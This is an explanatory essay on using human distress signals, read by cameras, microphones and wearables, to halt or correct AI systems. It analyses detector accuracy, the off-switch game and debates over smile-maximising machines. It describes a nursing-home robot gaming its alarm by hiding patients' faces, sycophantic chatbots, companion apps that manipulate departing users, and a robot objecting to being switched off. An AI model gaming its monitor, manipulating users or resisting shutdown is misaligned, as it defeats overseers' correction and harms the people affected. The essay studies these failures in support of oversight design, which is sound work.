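# Human Distress as an Oversight Signal for AI: Evidence from Faces, Voices and Physiology

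## Signs of distress and what an oversight signal has to do

Distress detection is the use of software to estimate, from a person's face, voice, heartbeat or skin, whether that person is in pain, anxious or under acute stress. Much of the research has a medical purpose. Infants and people with advanced dementia cannot tell a nurse where it hurts, and a camera or wristband might help detect their pain. The same estimate could also guide an AI system. If the system does something that hurts or frightens a person, the person's reaction might serve as a cue for it to change what it is doing. An oversight signal is any human output that an AI system is designed to treat as a reason to correct or halt its actions.

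Suppose a robot in a nursing home is lifting a woman from her bed into a wheelchair. Halfway across, her brow drops, her eyes squeeze shut and her pulse climbs from 70 beats a minute to 95. The sling may be pinching her arm, she may have an arthritic hip that hurts however anyone moves her, she may be afraid of falling, or the sun may be in her eyes. Even if the software identifies the cause, it still has to choose a response. Stopping makes sense if the sling is pinching her, but if her hip hurts or she is afraid, leaving her suspended is probably worse than finishing quickly. A system that detects distress accurately can still be useless for deciding how to respond.

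### Pain, stress and anxiety

Distress here means an unpleasant state that a person wants to end. MeSH, the vocabulary librarians use to index medical papers, similarly defines psychological distress as a negative emotional state marked by physical or emotional discomfort, pain or anguish. The person's wish for the state to end matters when a machine has to decide whether to stop. For example, people on a roller coaster scream and sweat, but most of them don't want the operator to stop the ride.

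Pain is one form of distress. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines it as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that is. Nociception is the nervous system's processing of stimuli that damage tissue or could do so, and it can occur without felt pain. In *Variations of nociception level (NOL®) measurements during robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy*, Heiden, Hoefermann and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of 33 men under general anaesthesia. When surgeons pumped gas into the abdomen to make room for their instruments, the average score on an index of nociception rose from 10 to 35 (out of 100) within five minutes, while a separate index of how deeply the men were anaesthetised hardly changed. The men's bodies were reacting to the surgery, though presumably none of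 them felt pain.

People can also feel pain when doctors can find no bodily damage. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* lists fibromyalgia and chronic migraine among the conditions in which this happens. In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object that the official definition ties pain to tissue damage but also allows pain without it, so a patient who claims to be in pain and an examiner who finds no damage can both be right. A machine's designers would have to program a way to settle such disagreements. The IASP's notes on its definition suggest respecting the reports of people who can speak, and add that a person who cannot communicate may still be in pain.

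Whether stopping would help depends partly on whether a person is stressed or anxious. The World Health Organization's question-and-answer page *Stress* (2026) describes stress as worry or mental tension caused by a difficult situation. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health's *I’m So Stressed Out! Infographic*, stress generally has an external cause and fades once the situation is over, whereas anxiety persists even with no immediate threat. So a robot that is causing stress can relieve it by stopping, but if the woman in the sling was anxious before the robot entered the room, stopping may not help her. The two states are hard to tell apart from outside because they share many bodily symptoms, including tension and high blood pressure.

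### What the sensors record

*Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 narrative review, sorts the common inputs into video, audio and physiological signals, none of which records the feeling itself.

Video software usually breaks the face down into facial action units, each of which is one coded movement, such as lowering the brow. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the coding system in 1978. Trained people once did all the coding by hand, scoring each movement from 0 (absent) to 5 (strongest), and programs such as OpenFace now do it automatically. Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang (2026), in *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, describe a widely used pain score, the Prkachin and Solomon pain intensity, that adds up four parts of a grimace:

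score = brow lowering + tightening around the eyes + nose wrinkling or upper-lip raising + eye closing

Two of the four parts cover a pair of action units each, and only the higher score in each pair counts. Eye closing scores only 0 or 1, so the total runs from 0 to 16. If the woman in the sling lowers her brow at strength 3, tightens her eyelids at 4, doesn't move her nose or lip, and shuts her eyes, she scores 8. Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang note that how well the automatic tools work depends on pose, camera angle and anything blocking the view, such as a robot's own arm, and that the score can vary with the tool that coded the face.

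A microphone picks up prosody (the pitch, loudness, rhythm and tone of speech). It also picks up groans and cries, which *AVPENet*, a 2026 pain-estimation system, combines with images of the face.

Wearable devices measure the effects of the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart and sweat glands without conscious effort. Electrodermal activity is the change in the skin's electrical conductance as sweat reaches the surface. The 2026 review *Pain assessment using physiological responses/markers in different types of pain* describes detectors that use both its slowly changing level and the short peaks above that level. Devices measure heart rate with electrodes on the chest or a light shone into the skin. Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between beats. Successive gaps of 0.80, 0.88 and 0.78 seconds are more variable than gaps of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.80, even though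 the pulse is much the same. The gaps usually become more even under stress.

They also become more even during exercise, and a hot room makes people sweat. The operating-theatre finger clip that Heiden and colleagues studied combines pulse, skin conductance, temperature and movement into a single index, partly because any one of these is easy to misread. Blood loss, body position and common heart drugs all shift heart rate or blood pressure with no change in pain.

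### No direct measure of the feeling

No instrument measures the feeling of distress directly, so researchers can't check a distress detector the way a thermometer maker checks a new thermometer against a better one. Instead, they train and test every detector using proxies for distress. The proxy used for testing is usually called "ground truth", which makes it sound more reliable than it is.

The most respected stand-in is the person's own report, typically a number from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst imaginable). It is the only one that comes from the person who has the feeling, but it is unavailable for the people who most need a detector. People also use the scale differently. In the data behind *EEG-Based Acute Pain Classification* (2025), some volunteers rarely went above 60 on a scale of 100. Reports also come late, after the person has thought about the experience. *Stress Detection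 from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025) mentions one remedy, a joystick that people use to rate their state continuously, though the set-up depends on the task and the setting. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026) warns that labels can miss what participants felt.

Observers can rate the pain of people who cannot rate it themselves, but the observers' own beliefs affect the ratings. Gkikas (2024), in *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning*, notes that the relationship between observer and patient can heavily distort the rating, as can racial and cultural bias. *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* reports that observers differ from each other by 0.8 to 1.2 points on average, and that a conventionally trained detector has an average error of 0.68 points on a standard set of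 videos of shoulder patients. If the two figures are comparable, the detector's ratings are closer to its labels than observers' ratings are to one another. This is more likely because the detector has learned the habits of whoever produced the labels than because it judges pain better than people do.

The third option is to use the strength of the stimulus instead of anyone's opinion. *EEG-Based Acute Pain Classification* deliberately does this. Its classifier was trained to tell apart two levels of a painful stimulus using brain waves recorded at the scalp, without the volunteers' ratings. The paper's reasons are good. The stimulus level is certain, it does not vary with mood, and its timing is exact to the millisecond. But the resulting classifier detects stimulus settings. If a volunteer hardly minded the stronger setting and the classifier reported mild pain, the scoring would count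 a correct answer as a mistake.

The choice of label affects the results. *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (2025) describes a comparison by Yang and colleagues of three labels for emotion data: the emotion the task was meant to produce, the one participants reported and the one an observer saw. Software predicted the participants' own reports least accurately. *Translating Emotions to Annotations* attributes this to the uncertainty people add when they interpret their feelings. Another possible explanation is that bodily responses follow the task more closely than the feeling, which would be a more serious problem for detecting distress (psychologists have long disputed how closely expressions match feelings). In either case, a developer can raise a detector's accuracy by picking an easier target, so an accuracy figure means little without knowing what the target was.

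### Scoring a detector

Suppose the nursing-home robot carries out 1,000 lifts, and that for once everybody knows which patients were in distress.

| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the detector catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. The base rate is how often the state occurs, here in 100 of 1,000 lifts, or 10%. If the base rate falls while sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, a larger share of the alarms is false.

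Most detectors produce a score and trigger an alarm when it exceeds a threshold that somebody has to choose. A lower threshold catches more distress but causes more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random real case scores above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three distressed patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two calm ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The distressed patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one distressed and one calm patient, so the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't reflect the chosen threshold or the base rate, which both affect how many alarms a nurse has to answer and how many of them are false.

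A test's result also depends on whose data it uses. One person's resting pulse may be 55 and another's 85, and software trained on recordings of both can do well by recognising the person. A cross-subject test prevents this by using only people whose data was not used in training. Data from a separate study makes the test harder still. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* (2025) describes a classifier meant to tell from brain waves whether someone was looking at pictures of pain. It did no better than chance on samples other than the one used to develop it.

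### Signals that people mean to send

A stop button needs none of these statistical methods. Like a spoken "stop" or a low rating, it is a signal that a person gives on purpose. Its meaning is fixed in advance, so the machine doesn't have to infer the person's state of mind. AI companies have built the equivalent for whole computing centres. OpenAI's *Control Room*, described in November 2026, is a central system that tracks the jobs its models are running across the company's research computers. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt is part of a larger set of safeguards that OpenAI laid out the same month in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

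An implicit signal is a reaction read from someone who did not mean to send a message, such as a grimace, a faster pulse, or an error-related potential, a brain response to noticing an error, which scalp electrodes can record. Implicit signals are attractive because they can reveal problems that people can't or won't report. A grimace requires much less of a person than pressing a button, which they can do only if they are awake, able to reach it, aware that something is wrong and willing to complain.

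The two kinds of signal also differ in what their absence means. If a capable adult has a button and does not press it, that is decent evidence that the person is content to go on. The absence of a grimace could mean that the person is comfortable or stoical, or that a blanket is hiding the face from the camera. Control Room has a similar problem, and its designers made model output stop if Control Room itself goes down. A robot that followed the same rule would halt whenever its patient turned her head away from the camera.

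### Six requirements

Either kind of signal can drive a closed loop, in which the measured signal changes the machine's action and sensors then measure the result. An implicit signal would have to meet six requirements before anyone could depend on it in that role.

1. It catches most harms. High sensitivity to distress is necessary for this and not sufficient, because some harms do not hurt at the time. A robot that hands out the wrong tablets may leave everyone looking perfectly calm.

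2. It raises few false alarms. Each one costs something, if only a nurse's walk down the corridor, and staff who answer too many will start to ignore the alarm or switch it off.

3. It arrives in time. What counts as in time depends on the machine. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, from August 2026, OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A computing job can wait that long for a verdict, but a patient in a sling cannot. Sensors have delays of their own, since sweat takes a second or more to change the skin's conductance.

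4. Someone can trace it to the AI system's action. This is attribution, and it is difficult even where staff record every event. In the operations that Heiden and colleagues studied, the nociception index fell after staff tilted the patients head-down. Tilting should not relieve anything, and the researchers suspected that painkillers given at about the same time were responsible.

5. It works for everyone affected. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, so a camera tuned to grimaces may pass over some of the patients whom the robot lifts most often. "Everyone affected" also takes in people whom no sensor is pointed at, such as the patient in the next bed.

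6. The system it governs cannot profit from suppressing it. If the robot's training rewards it for lifts without alarms, gentle handling is one way to earn the reward. Turning the patient's face away from the camera is another, and so is lifting her just after her sedative. No accuracy score from a laboratory tests for this, because in the laboratory nothing is trying to keep the reading low.

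## Theoretical arguments for and against using distress to stop a machine

People already treat one another's distress as a reason to stop. Some social animals break off an attack when their opponent shows submission, and in the 1990s the psychologist James Blair proposed that humans have a similar violence inhibition mechanism, in which a victim's distress normally halts aggression. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder*, a 2024 review, divides this process into two stages, in which the aggressor first perceives the distress and then stops moving. It cites a study in which sad faces stopped children's aggression. If people have such a mechanism, perhaps engineers can build a similar one into machines.

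In *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, Blair explains how children might learn to avoid hurting others. When one child hits another and makes them cry, the first child finds the crying unpleasant, and eventually the idea of hitting becomes unpleasant too. Blair thinks this works better than physical punishment because the victim's distress is present every time, while punishment comes late and only when a parent is around, so the child mostly learns to fear the parent. That reliability would also be useful in a training signal for a machine, and engineers would not have to specify in advance everything that counts as harm.

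Much of Blair's evidence comes from people with psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness and lack of remorse. In several studies, they had weaker bodily reactions than other people to sad and fearful faces. Newer results cast doubt on this. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* (Stein, Gehrer and colleagues, 2024) compared 65 imprisoned violent offenders with 60 other people. In one task, participants looked for the odd one out among eight faces and named its emotion. They took about 1.65 seconds on average when the face was fearful and 2.20 seconds when it was neutral. The offenders, including the 21 who qualified as psychopathic, showed the same pattern as the comparison group. These men could apparently recognise fear but had committed violent crimes anyway. The finding weakens Blair's explanation of psychopathy and suggests that the ability to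 recognise distress may not be enough to make a machine behave well.

Orders can override the brake too. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a "student" who pretended to be in pain and eventually begged them to stop. In the version that Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) describe in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching…*, 40% of participants continued to the maximum voltage.

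### Proposals for empathetic machines

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, distrusted fixed laws of robot behaviour because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine might look for loopholes. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotion. Human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had done, and unhappiness would discourage it. The machine would also learn to predict happiness, so it wouldn't have to wait for people's reactions. Hibbard warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, which raises the average. He recommended a mother's love as the model instead, with the most attention going to the child who needs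 it.

Others want machines to do more than recognise distress. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021), in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, distinguish cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) from emotional empathy (sharing the feeling). They argue that moral decisions require empathy and that "All machines by default are psychopaths", though they regard cognitive empathy as the minimum a machine needs. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, argue that artificial empathy should include affect, meaning something in the machine that plays the role of feeling, because otherwise the machine might recognise pain and be unmoved by it.

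One proposed way to give a machine something like feelings is to make it keep its own virtual body within safe limits. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025) recounts that Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, two of Christov-Moore's coauthors, suggested in 2019 that such a machine would gain a kind of vulnerability. Hibbard would have disagreed with this approach, because he thought it very dangerous to give machines any interests of their own. A machine with a body to protect does have an extra reason to avoid being switched off.

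Wyrick tested a much simpler form of artificial empathy by training small neural networks on a cooperative game about a frog and a toad, in which loss of energy represented distress. Networks of a suitable size learned to use some of the same internal units for their own distress and the other player's. The game has no faces or voices, so the result concerns what a machine does with distress after something else has detected it. Wyrick also points out that people overwhelmed by another person's pain may try to relieve their own discomfort, for example by looking away, instead of helping.

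### Producing the sign without the state

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, thought Hibbard's machine would end up doing something much worse than looking away. In a mailing-list message that Hibbard (2003) quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky objected that a euphoria-inducing drug would satisfy the machine's goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". In his view, the machine would seem to work until it had the power to make them. By 2006 he had changed the example to a galaxy covered in molecular smiley faces.

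Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. In a mailing-list message the same year, he added that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, software would recognise expressions more accurately than people do (Hibbard, 2006). He had also revised the proposal in 2004 so that the machine keeps updating its idea of happiness, and agreement from the people it currently recognises as human reinforces the updates.

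In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that training examples never determine where a category ends. Photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats leave open whether a molecular smiley face counts as a smile, because none of them shows anything like one. People easily exclude it because they know what they want the category for, but the photographs don't contain that knowledge. Yudkowsky also argued that even if Hibbard had a perfect smile detector, it wouldn't help. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could wire their faces into permanent smiles. The 2004 revision has the same weakness, because a machine can manufacture signs of agreement too.

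Hibbard was surely right that a superintelligent machine could tell a smiley from a person. But that ability wouldn't change which of them its reward counted, or stop the machine from altering the person. *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) later conceded that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but called it moot.

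The problem can arise without superintelligence, and it applies equally to a machine that avoids signs of distress. The nursing-home robot can turn patients away from the camera without any concept of deceit. If gentler handling cuts its alarms from 10% of lifts to 6%, and hiding patients' faces cuts them to 1%, training that rewards fewer alarms will favour hiding faces.

One possible remedy is to keep the detector separate from the machine. *Training neural networks to detect suffering*, a blog post, describes a neural network that would learn from images labelled "suffering" or "no suffering", monitor an AI system's output and predictions, and shut the system off if necessary. This removes the direct reward for a low reading, but the system still gains from keeping the reading low if being shut off would lose it some other reward. The post also suggests inferring suffering from a person's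 struggle to prevent something. Brian Tomasik objected in a comment that an AI could take away the ability to struggle. The author suggested asking whether the person would struggle if they could, which Tomasik thought might be hard to define. For example, an electron wired to a loudspeaker that plays "Get away from me" whenever a negative charge approaches would also seem to struggle.

### The off-switch game

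Hibbard's machine pursues the happy face itself. A machine could instead treat a face as evidence about whether its action is good for the person. Such a machine would gain nothing by turning the patient away from the camera, because she would be no better off and it would have less information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine of this kind would let a person switch it off, and the same reasoning applies when the person grimaces instead.

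In the game, a robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to a human, and it has only a rough estimate of U. It has three options:

- act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

A human who knows U and chooses well allows the action if U is positive and blocks it if U is negative. Blocking yields 0, so deferring to that human is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), the value of the better of the other two options.

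Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting without deferring is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40 on average. Deferring is worth 0.90, because the human blocks the action when it would do harm. A robot trying to maximise U therefore has an incentive to leave the switch alone.

This depends on the robot's uncertainty. If it were sure of U, it would have nothing to learn from the human and would defer only to someone who never made mistakes. But designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an underconfident robot is easy to correct but doesn't achieve much.

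The human also has to know what the action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly assumes that the human knows the action's utility and the robot doesn't. A woman in a sling knows whether it is pinching her, but she probably doesn't know whether the robot is handing her the right tablet.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who makes mistakes. In their model the probability of allowing an action is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human. With β = 1, the human in the example wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time but allows the bad one less than 1% of the time, and deferring is still worth about 0.65. These errors do little damage because they happen mostly when little is at stake. A distress detector may fail just as often when the stakes are high, because a blanket over the face hides the pain of a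 broken wrist as well as that of a bruise.

If the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the robot's next-best option is

advantage = σ² × (how steeply the chance of permission rises with U) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if it were overruled at random, for example by lightning striking its power supply. The other term is what it gains because humans, unlike lightning, tend to intervene when something is wrong. A robot should stop for a distress signal only if the signal tracks harm closely enough for the gain to outweigh the loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They say it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because a toddler is unlikely to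 understand what is wrong with the car's driving. A car that stopped whenever the toddler cried would have much the same problem.

Another limitation of their model is that the robot learns about U only from the switch. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. A camera pointed at the patient's face is such a source, so a robot that relied heavily on its reading of her face could have less reason to respect her stop button.

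### When the signal is noisy

In the same example, suppose the human has no switch, and the robot goes ahead unless a distress detector raises an alarm in time to prevent the action. Let s be the detector's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that it wrongly stops. Obeying it is worth

0.9(1 − f) − 0.5(1 − s)

The formula counts the good actions that survive false alarms and subtracts the harm that gets past the detector.

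| What the robot does | s | f | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys a perfect detector | 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Obeys a fair detector | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Ignores the detector | – | – | 0.40 |
| Obeys a poor detector | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.34 |

The robot should ignore the poor detector, even though it does better than guessing. The break-even point is s = 1.8f, so a detector has to fire at least 1.8 times as often for harmful actions as for harmless ones, and the poor detector fires only 1.5 times as often.

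These figures are based on two generous assumptions. The first is that every harm causes distress. If only half the harms do, and the fair detector fires at its false-alarm rate of 0.3 on the rest, its sensitivity to harm drops from 0.7 to 0.5. Obeying it is then worth 0.38, slightly less than ignoring it. The second is that the alarm comes in time, when people usually grimace because something already hurts. If every harm causes distress but each alarm comes when half the damage is done, obeying the fair detector is worth about 0.31.

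When the stakes are higher, a weak detector can make a dangerous action less bad without making it acceptable. If the bad outcome is worth −50 instead of −5, acting without a detector is worth −4.1, and acting unless the fair detector fires is worth −0.87. That is a big improvement, but switching off is worth 0, so the robot should switch off even when the detector doesn't fire.

### When distress is rare

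In the example, one action in ten was harmful, but a machine that people would tolerate for a whole day presumably hurts them much less often. Suppose a robot working beside somebody causes distress in one minute out of every 1,000, and its detector, which is far better than the fair one above, checks every minute with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

If one minute in 1,000 involves distress, a detector that catches 90% of those minutes and raises false alarms in 5% of the others will average 0.9 real alarms and about 50 false ones per 1,000 minutes. Only about 1.8% of its alarms are real (0.9/(0.9 + 49.95)). Over an eight-hour day (480 minutes), it raises about 24 false alarms, with a real one every two or three days.

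Greater sensitivity hardly helps. A detector that caught every case would raise the share of real alarms only to 2.0%. The false alarms have to go, and for half of all alarms to be real, there can be only 0.9 false ones in 999 minutes. That requires a specificity of about 99.9%. (False alarms would probably come in runs, since someone who squints into the sun does so for several minutes. Staff might therefore face fewer than 24 separate interruptions, but the total time lost would be the same.)

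Whether 1.8% is too low depends on what the machine does when the alarm goes off. Stopping at every alarm means about 55 needless stops for each useful one. This is worthwhile if the harm that a useful stop prevents is more than 55 times as bad as a needless stop. A cleaning robot that pauses for two seconds can probably meet that condition. A robot that lowers a patient back into bed at every alarm probably can't, and staff could reasonably switch the detector off after a week.

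### Harm without distress and distress without harm

Better sensors would reduce these errors, but they can't detect a harm that causes no distress. Gonier and colleagues imagine an AI system that predicts a 60% chance of human extinction if population growth continues. To prevent it, the system releases a virus that sterilises half the people who catch it and has no other effects. They present this as the kind of cold logic that empathy should rule out. But a machine that monitored faces would detect nothing wrong until people began to wonder why they had no children. To identify the harm in time, it would have to predict how people would feel if they knew about the virus. Hibbard wanted machines to make such predictions, but cameras can't check them when they are made.

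Some harms please the person they affect. AI chatbots often flatter users and agree with them when they shouldn't, which is called sycophancy. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation that found sycophancy in about 58% of tested interactions with major language models. It also describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because, the company said, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. A camera pointed at the users might well have recorded satisfaction, and it might have recorded more distress if a better chatbot had told them they were wrong.

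Distress can also be unrelated to the machine, or be part of something that helps the person. A woman may cry at her desk about her divorce while an AI system sorts her email. After a knee operation, a physiotherapist bends the joint further than is comfortable because otherwise it may stay stiff. A robot that stopped at every wince could leave the patient unable to climb stairs. A chatbot with the same rule would stop explaining a cancer diagnosis when the patient became upset, or learn to leave out the prognosis. A more sensitive detector makes these problems worse because it picks up more of the distress. A pulse sensor can't show what the distress is about or whether the person accepts it for the sake of something else, and the machine would need both pieces of information to decide when to stop.

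Much AI work also happens with nobody nearby whose distress a camera or wristband could measure. Suppose a company sets 10,000 AI agents to work on a mathematical problem for 88 hours, which is equal to about a century of continuous work by a single agent. If some of the agents started doing something harmful, the people affected might be anywhere and might not find out until weeks later.

### People who won't switch it off

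Human feelings can also keep a dangerous machine running, which Knox and colleagues call the empathic shutdown problem. While the off-switch game is about whether a machine will let people turn it off, Knox and colleagues ask whether people who feel for an AI companion will be willing to turn it off, even if they believe it is dangerous. They compare such people to families who shield relatives who have committed crimes.

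This is still a hypothesis, though there is some evidence for parts of it. Horstmann and colleagues had 85 people spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot and then let them choose whether to switch it off. Participants left it on more often when it objected. The robot had done nothing wrong, so they lost nothing by leaving it on, and they might have acted differently if it had been dangerous. By contrast, Google engineer Blake Lemoine lost his job. After the company's chatbot LaMDA reportedly expressed fear of being turned off, he looked for a lawyer to represent it and disclosed company information while campaigning for its rights.

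Many users grieve for AI companions. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) found more than 80,000 posts about the end of such relationships on five Reddit forums. When the companion app Soulmate closed, users held digital funerals. Some products appear to make leaving harder on purpose. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research in which many companion apps answered users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, which sometimes increased activity afterward by up to 14-fold.

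Adding a distress detector to such an app could make matters worse. A user about to delete a companion may well be upset, and an AI system that treats distress as a reason to change course would have a reason to talk the user out of it. Even a deliberate signal doesn't help if attachment keeps the user from sending it. In the earlier example, a button that nobody presses leaves the average value at 0.40, the same as having no button. Knox and colleagues recommend that companions avoid expressing fear or suffering by default, except when designers genuinely believe that their system deserves moral protection.

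### A weak signal as one input among several

Most of these objections concern a machine that stops whenever it detects distress and otherwise carries on. Tomasik doubted suffering detectors but thought that recognising suffering might eventually be useful to AI systems as one consideration among others. The base-rate example gives this some support. Before any alarm, the odds that the robot is causing distress are 1 to 999. The detector is 18 times as likely to fire during such distress as at other times (90% against 5%), so an alarm raises the odds to 18 to 999. Suppose the sling also has a pressure sensor that is 50 times as likely to give a high reading when the robot is causing distress as when it isn't. If the detector fires and the sensor reads high, the odds rise to 900 to 999, a probability of about 47%.

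Multiplying the two sensors' error rates is valid only if the sensors go wrong for different reasons. A camera and a pulse monitor may both respond to the patient's fear of heights, so the second adds less than it seems to. The pressure sensor is more useful because it measures what the robot is doing to her, which also helps to establish whether the robot caused her distress.

A signal too weak to justify a stop can also justify a milder response. The robot could slow down, or ask the patient whether something hurts and act on her answer. With 24 false alarms a day, the question would become tiresome, though less so than 24 abandoned lifts. Asking wouldn't help a patient with advanced dementia who can't answer.

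## Psychological evidence on whether faces, voices and bodies show what people feel

The calculations above assigned each detector a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate, but human behaviour limits how good either can be. Better software won't find fear in a frightened patient's face if the face doesn't move, and a detector that uses only the face will confuse fear with concentration if people make the same expression for both. Psychologists have argued for decades about how closely expressions match feelings, mostly without machines in mind.

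### The dispute over facial expressions

Paul Ekman, who helped create the coding system for facial movements, is also the best-known defender of the basic-emotion view. This view holds that each of a handful of emotions (usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) has its own typical set of facial movements, shared by people everywhere. On this view, angry people typically furrow their brows, widen their eyes and tighten their lips. Supporters expect some variation, and they attribute larger exceptions to other influences, such as rules of politeness, deliberate suppression and regional "dialects" of expression.

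The rival view holds that emotions are socially constructed. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) calls this view constructivist. Its supporters think the exceptions are part of the emotion. Someone who is angry with their boss may smile, and someone who is angry with a jammed printer may scowl, because the two situations call for different behaviour. If Ekman is right, a detector can look for a known face and try to correct for whatever distorts it, but if the constructivists are right, there is often no underlying face to recover.

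*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on two properties of facial expressions, reliability and specificity. Reliability is how often people who have a feeling make the expected face. Specificity is how well the face singles out that feeling. A scowl has low specificity for anger if people also scowl when they are confused or have indigestion. These are the sensitivity and specificity of the face itself, not of software that reads it. The review treats rates of 70–90% as strong evidence for the common belief that faces reveal emotions, 40–69% as moderate and 20–39% as weak.

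Researchers usually test reliability by showing people something meant to move them, such as a film clip, and coding what their faces do. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled such studies for the six classic emotions. On average, people showed the full predicted expression in 13% of emotional episodes, or 23% when partial expressions were counted. The average correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was 0.30. The match was best for disgust and worst for surprise. In an earlier analysis of 37 articles, which Barrett and colleagues summarise, fear was the only emotion tested whose predicted expression did not appear more often than chance, a more worrying result for distress detection.

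*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply published in the psychology journal *Emotion*, uses the same figures to argue that the link is substantial. It puts the link at up to 50% larger than a typical effect in social psychology, and stronger than about three-quarters of the pooled results from that field and personality psychology. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because a correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a theory about people in general, but a robot has to judge one patient at one moment. If feeling and expression both follow bell curves with that correlation, and two episodes are picked at random, the one with the stronger feeling will also have the stronger expression about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

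Barrett and colleagues report that studies outside the laboratory, where emotions may be stronger than those film clips produce, tend to give similar results. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and supposedly reveals real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. If expressions of distress work the same way, a patient alone with a robot might show less distress than one with a nurse at the bedside.

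Much less is known about specificity, because most studies don't report how often the expected face appears when the emotion is absent. If an expression appears in 23% of frightened moments and 1% of other moments, it is 23 times as likely during fear and makes a useful alarm. If it appears in 20% of other moments, it is almost useless. Low reliability therefore doesn't rule out using a fearful face as a reason to stop, but it does make a calm face a poor reason to continue. Even with the 1% figure, seeing no fear expression lowers the odds of fear by only about a fifth, because the expression is missing in 77% of frightened moments and 99% of others.

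### Beyond the textbook faces

These results concern a short list of predicted expressions, and faces may carry information that the list leaves out. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, published in 2024, analysed 45,231 videos of people reacting to evocative material, largely in North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers looked for any dimensions of expression that varied with the feelings people reported, rather than checking for six predetermined expressions, and found at least 12. To identify the movements involved, they used a neural network to measure 31 action units and five other actions, such as putting a hand over the face, in one frame per second of each video.

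This is probably the best evidence here for the optimists, because it suggests that a detector could learn useful patterns that aren't on Ekman's list. But the individual differences were very large, and with 45,000 recordings even a slight link between face and feeling can be statistically significant. A slight link would be enough to support a theory of emotion, but it would be of little help to the woman in the sling.

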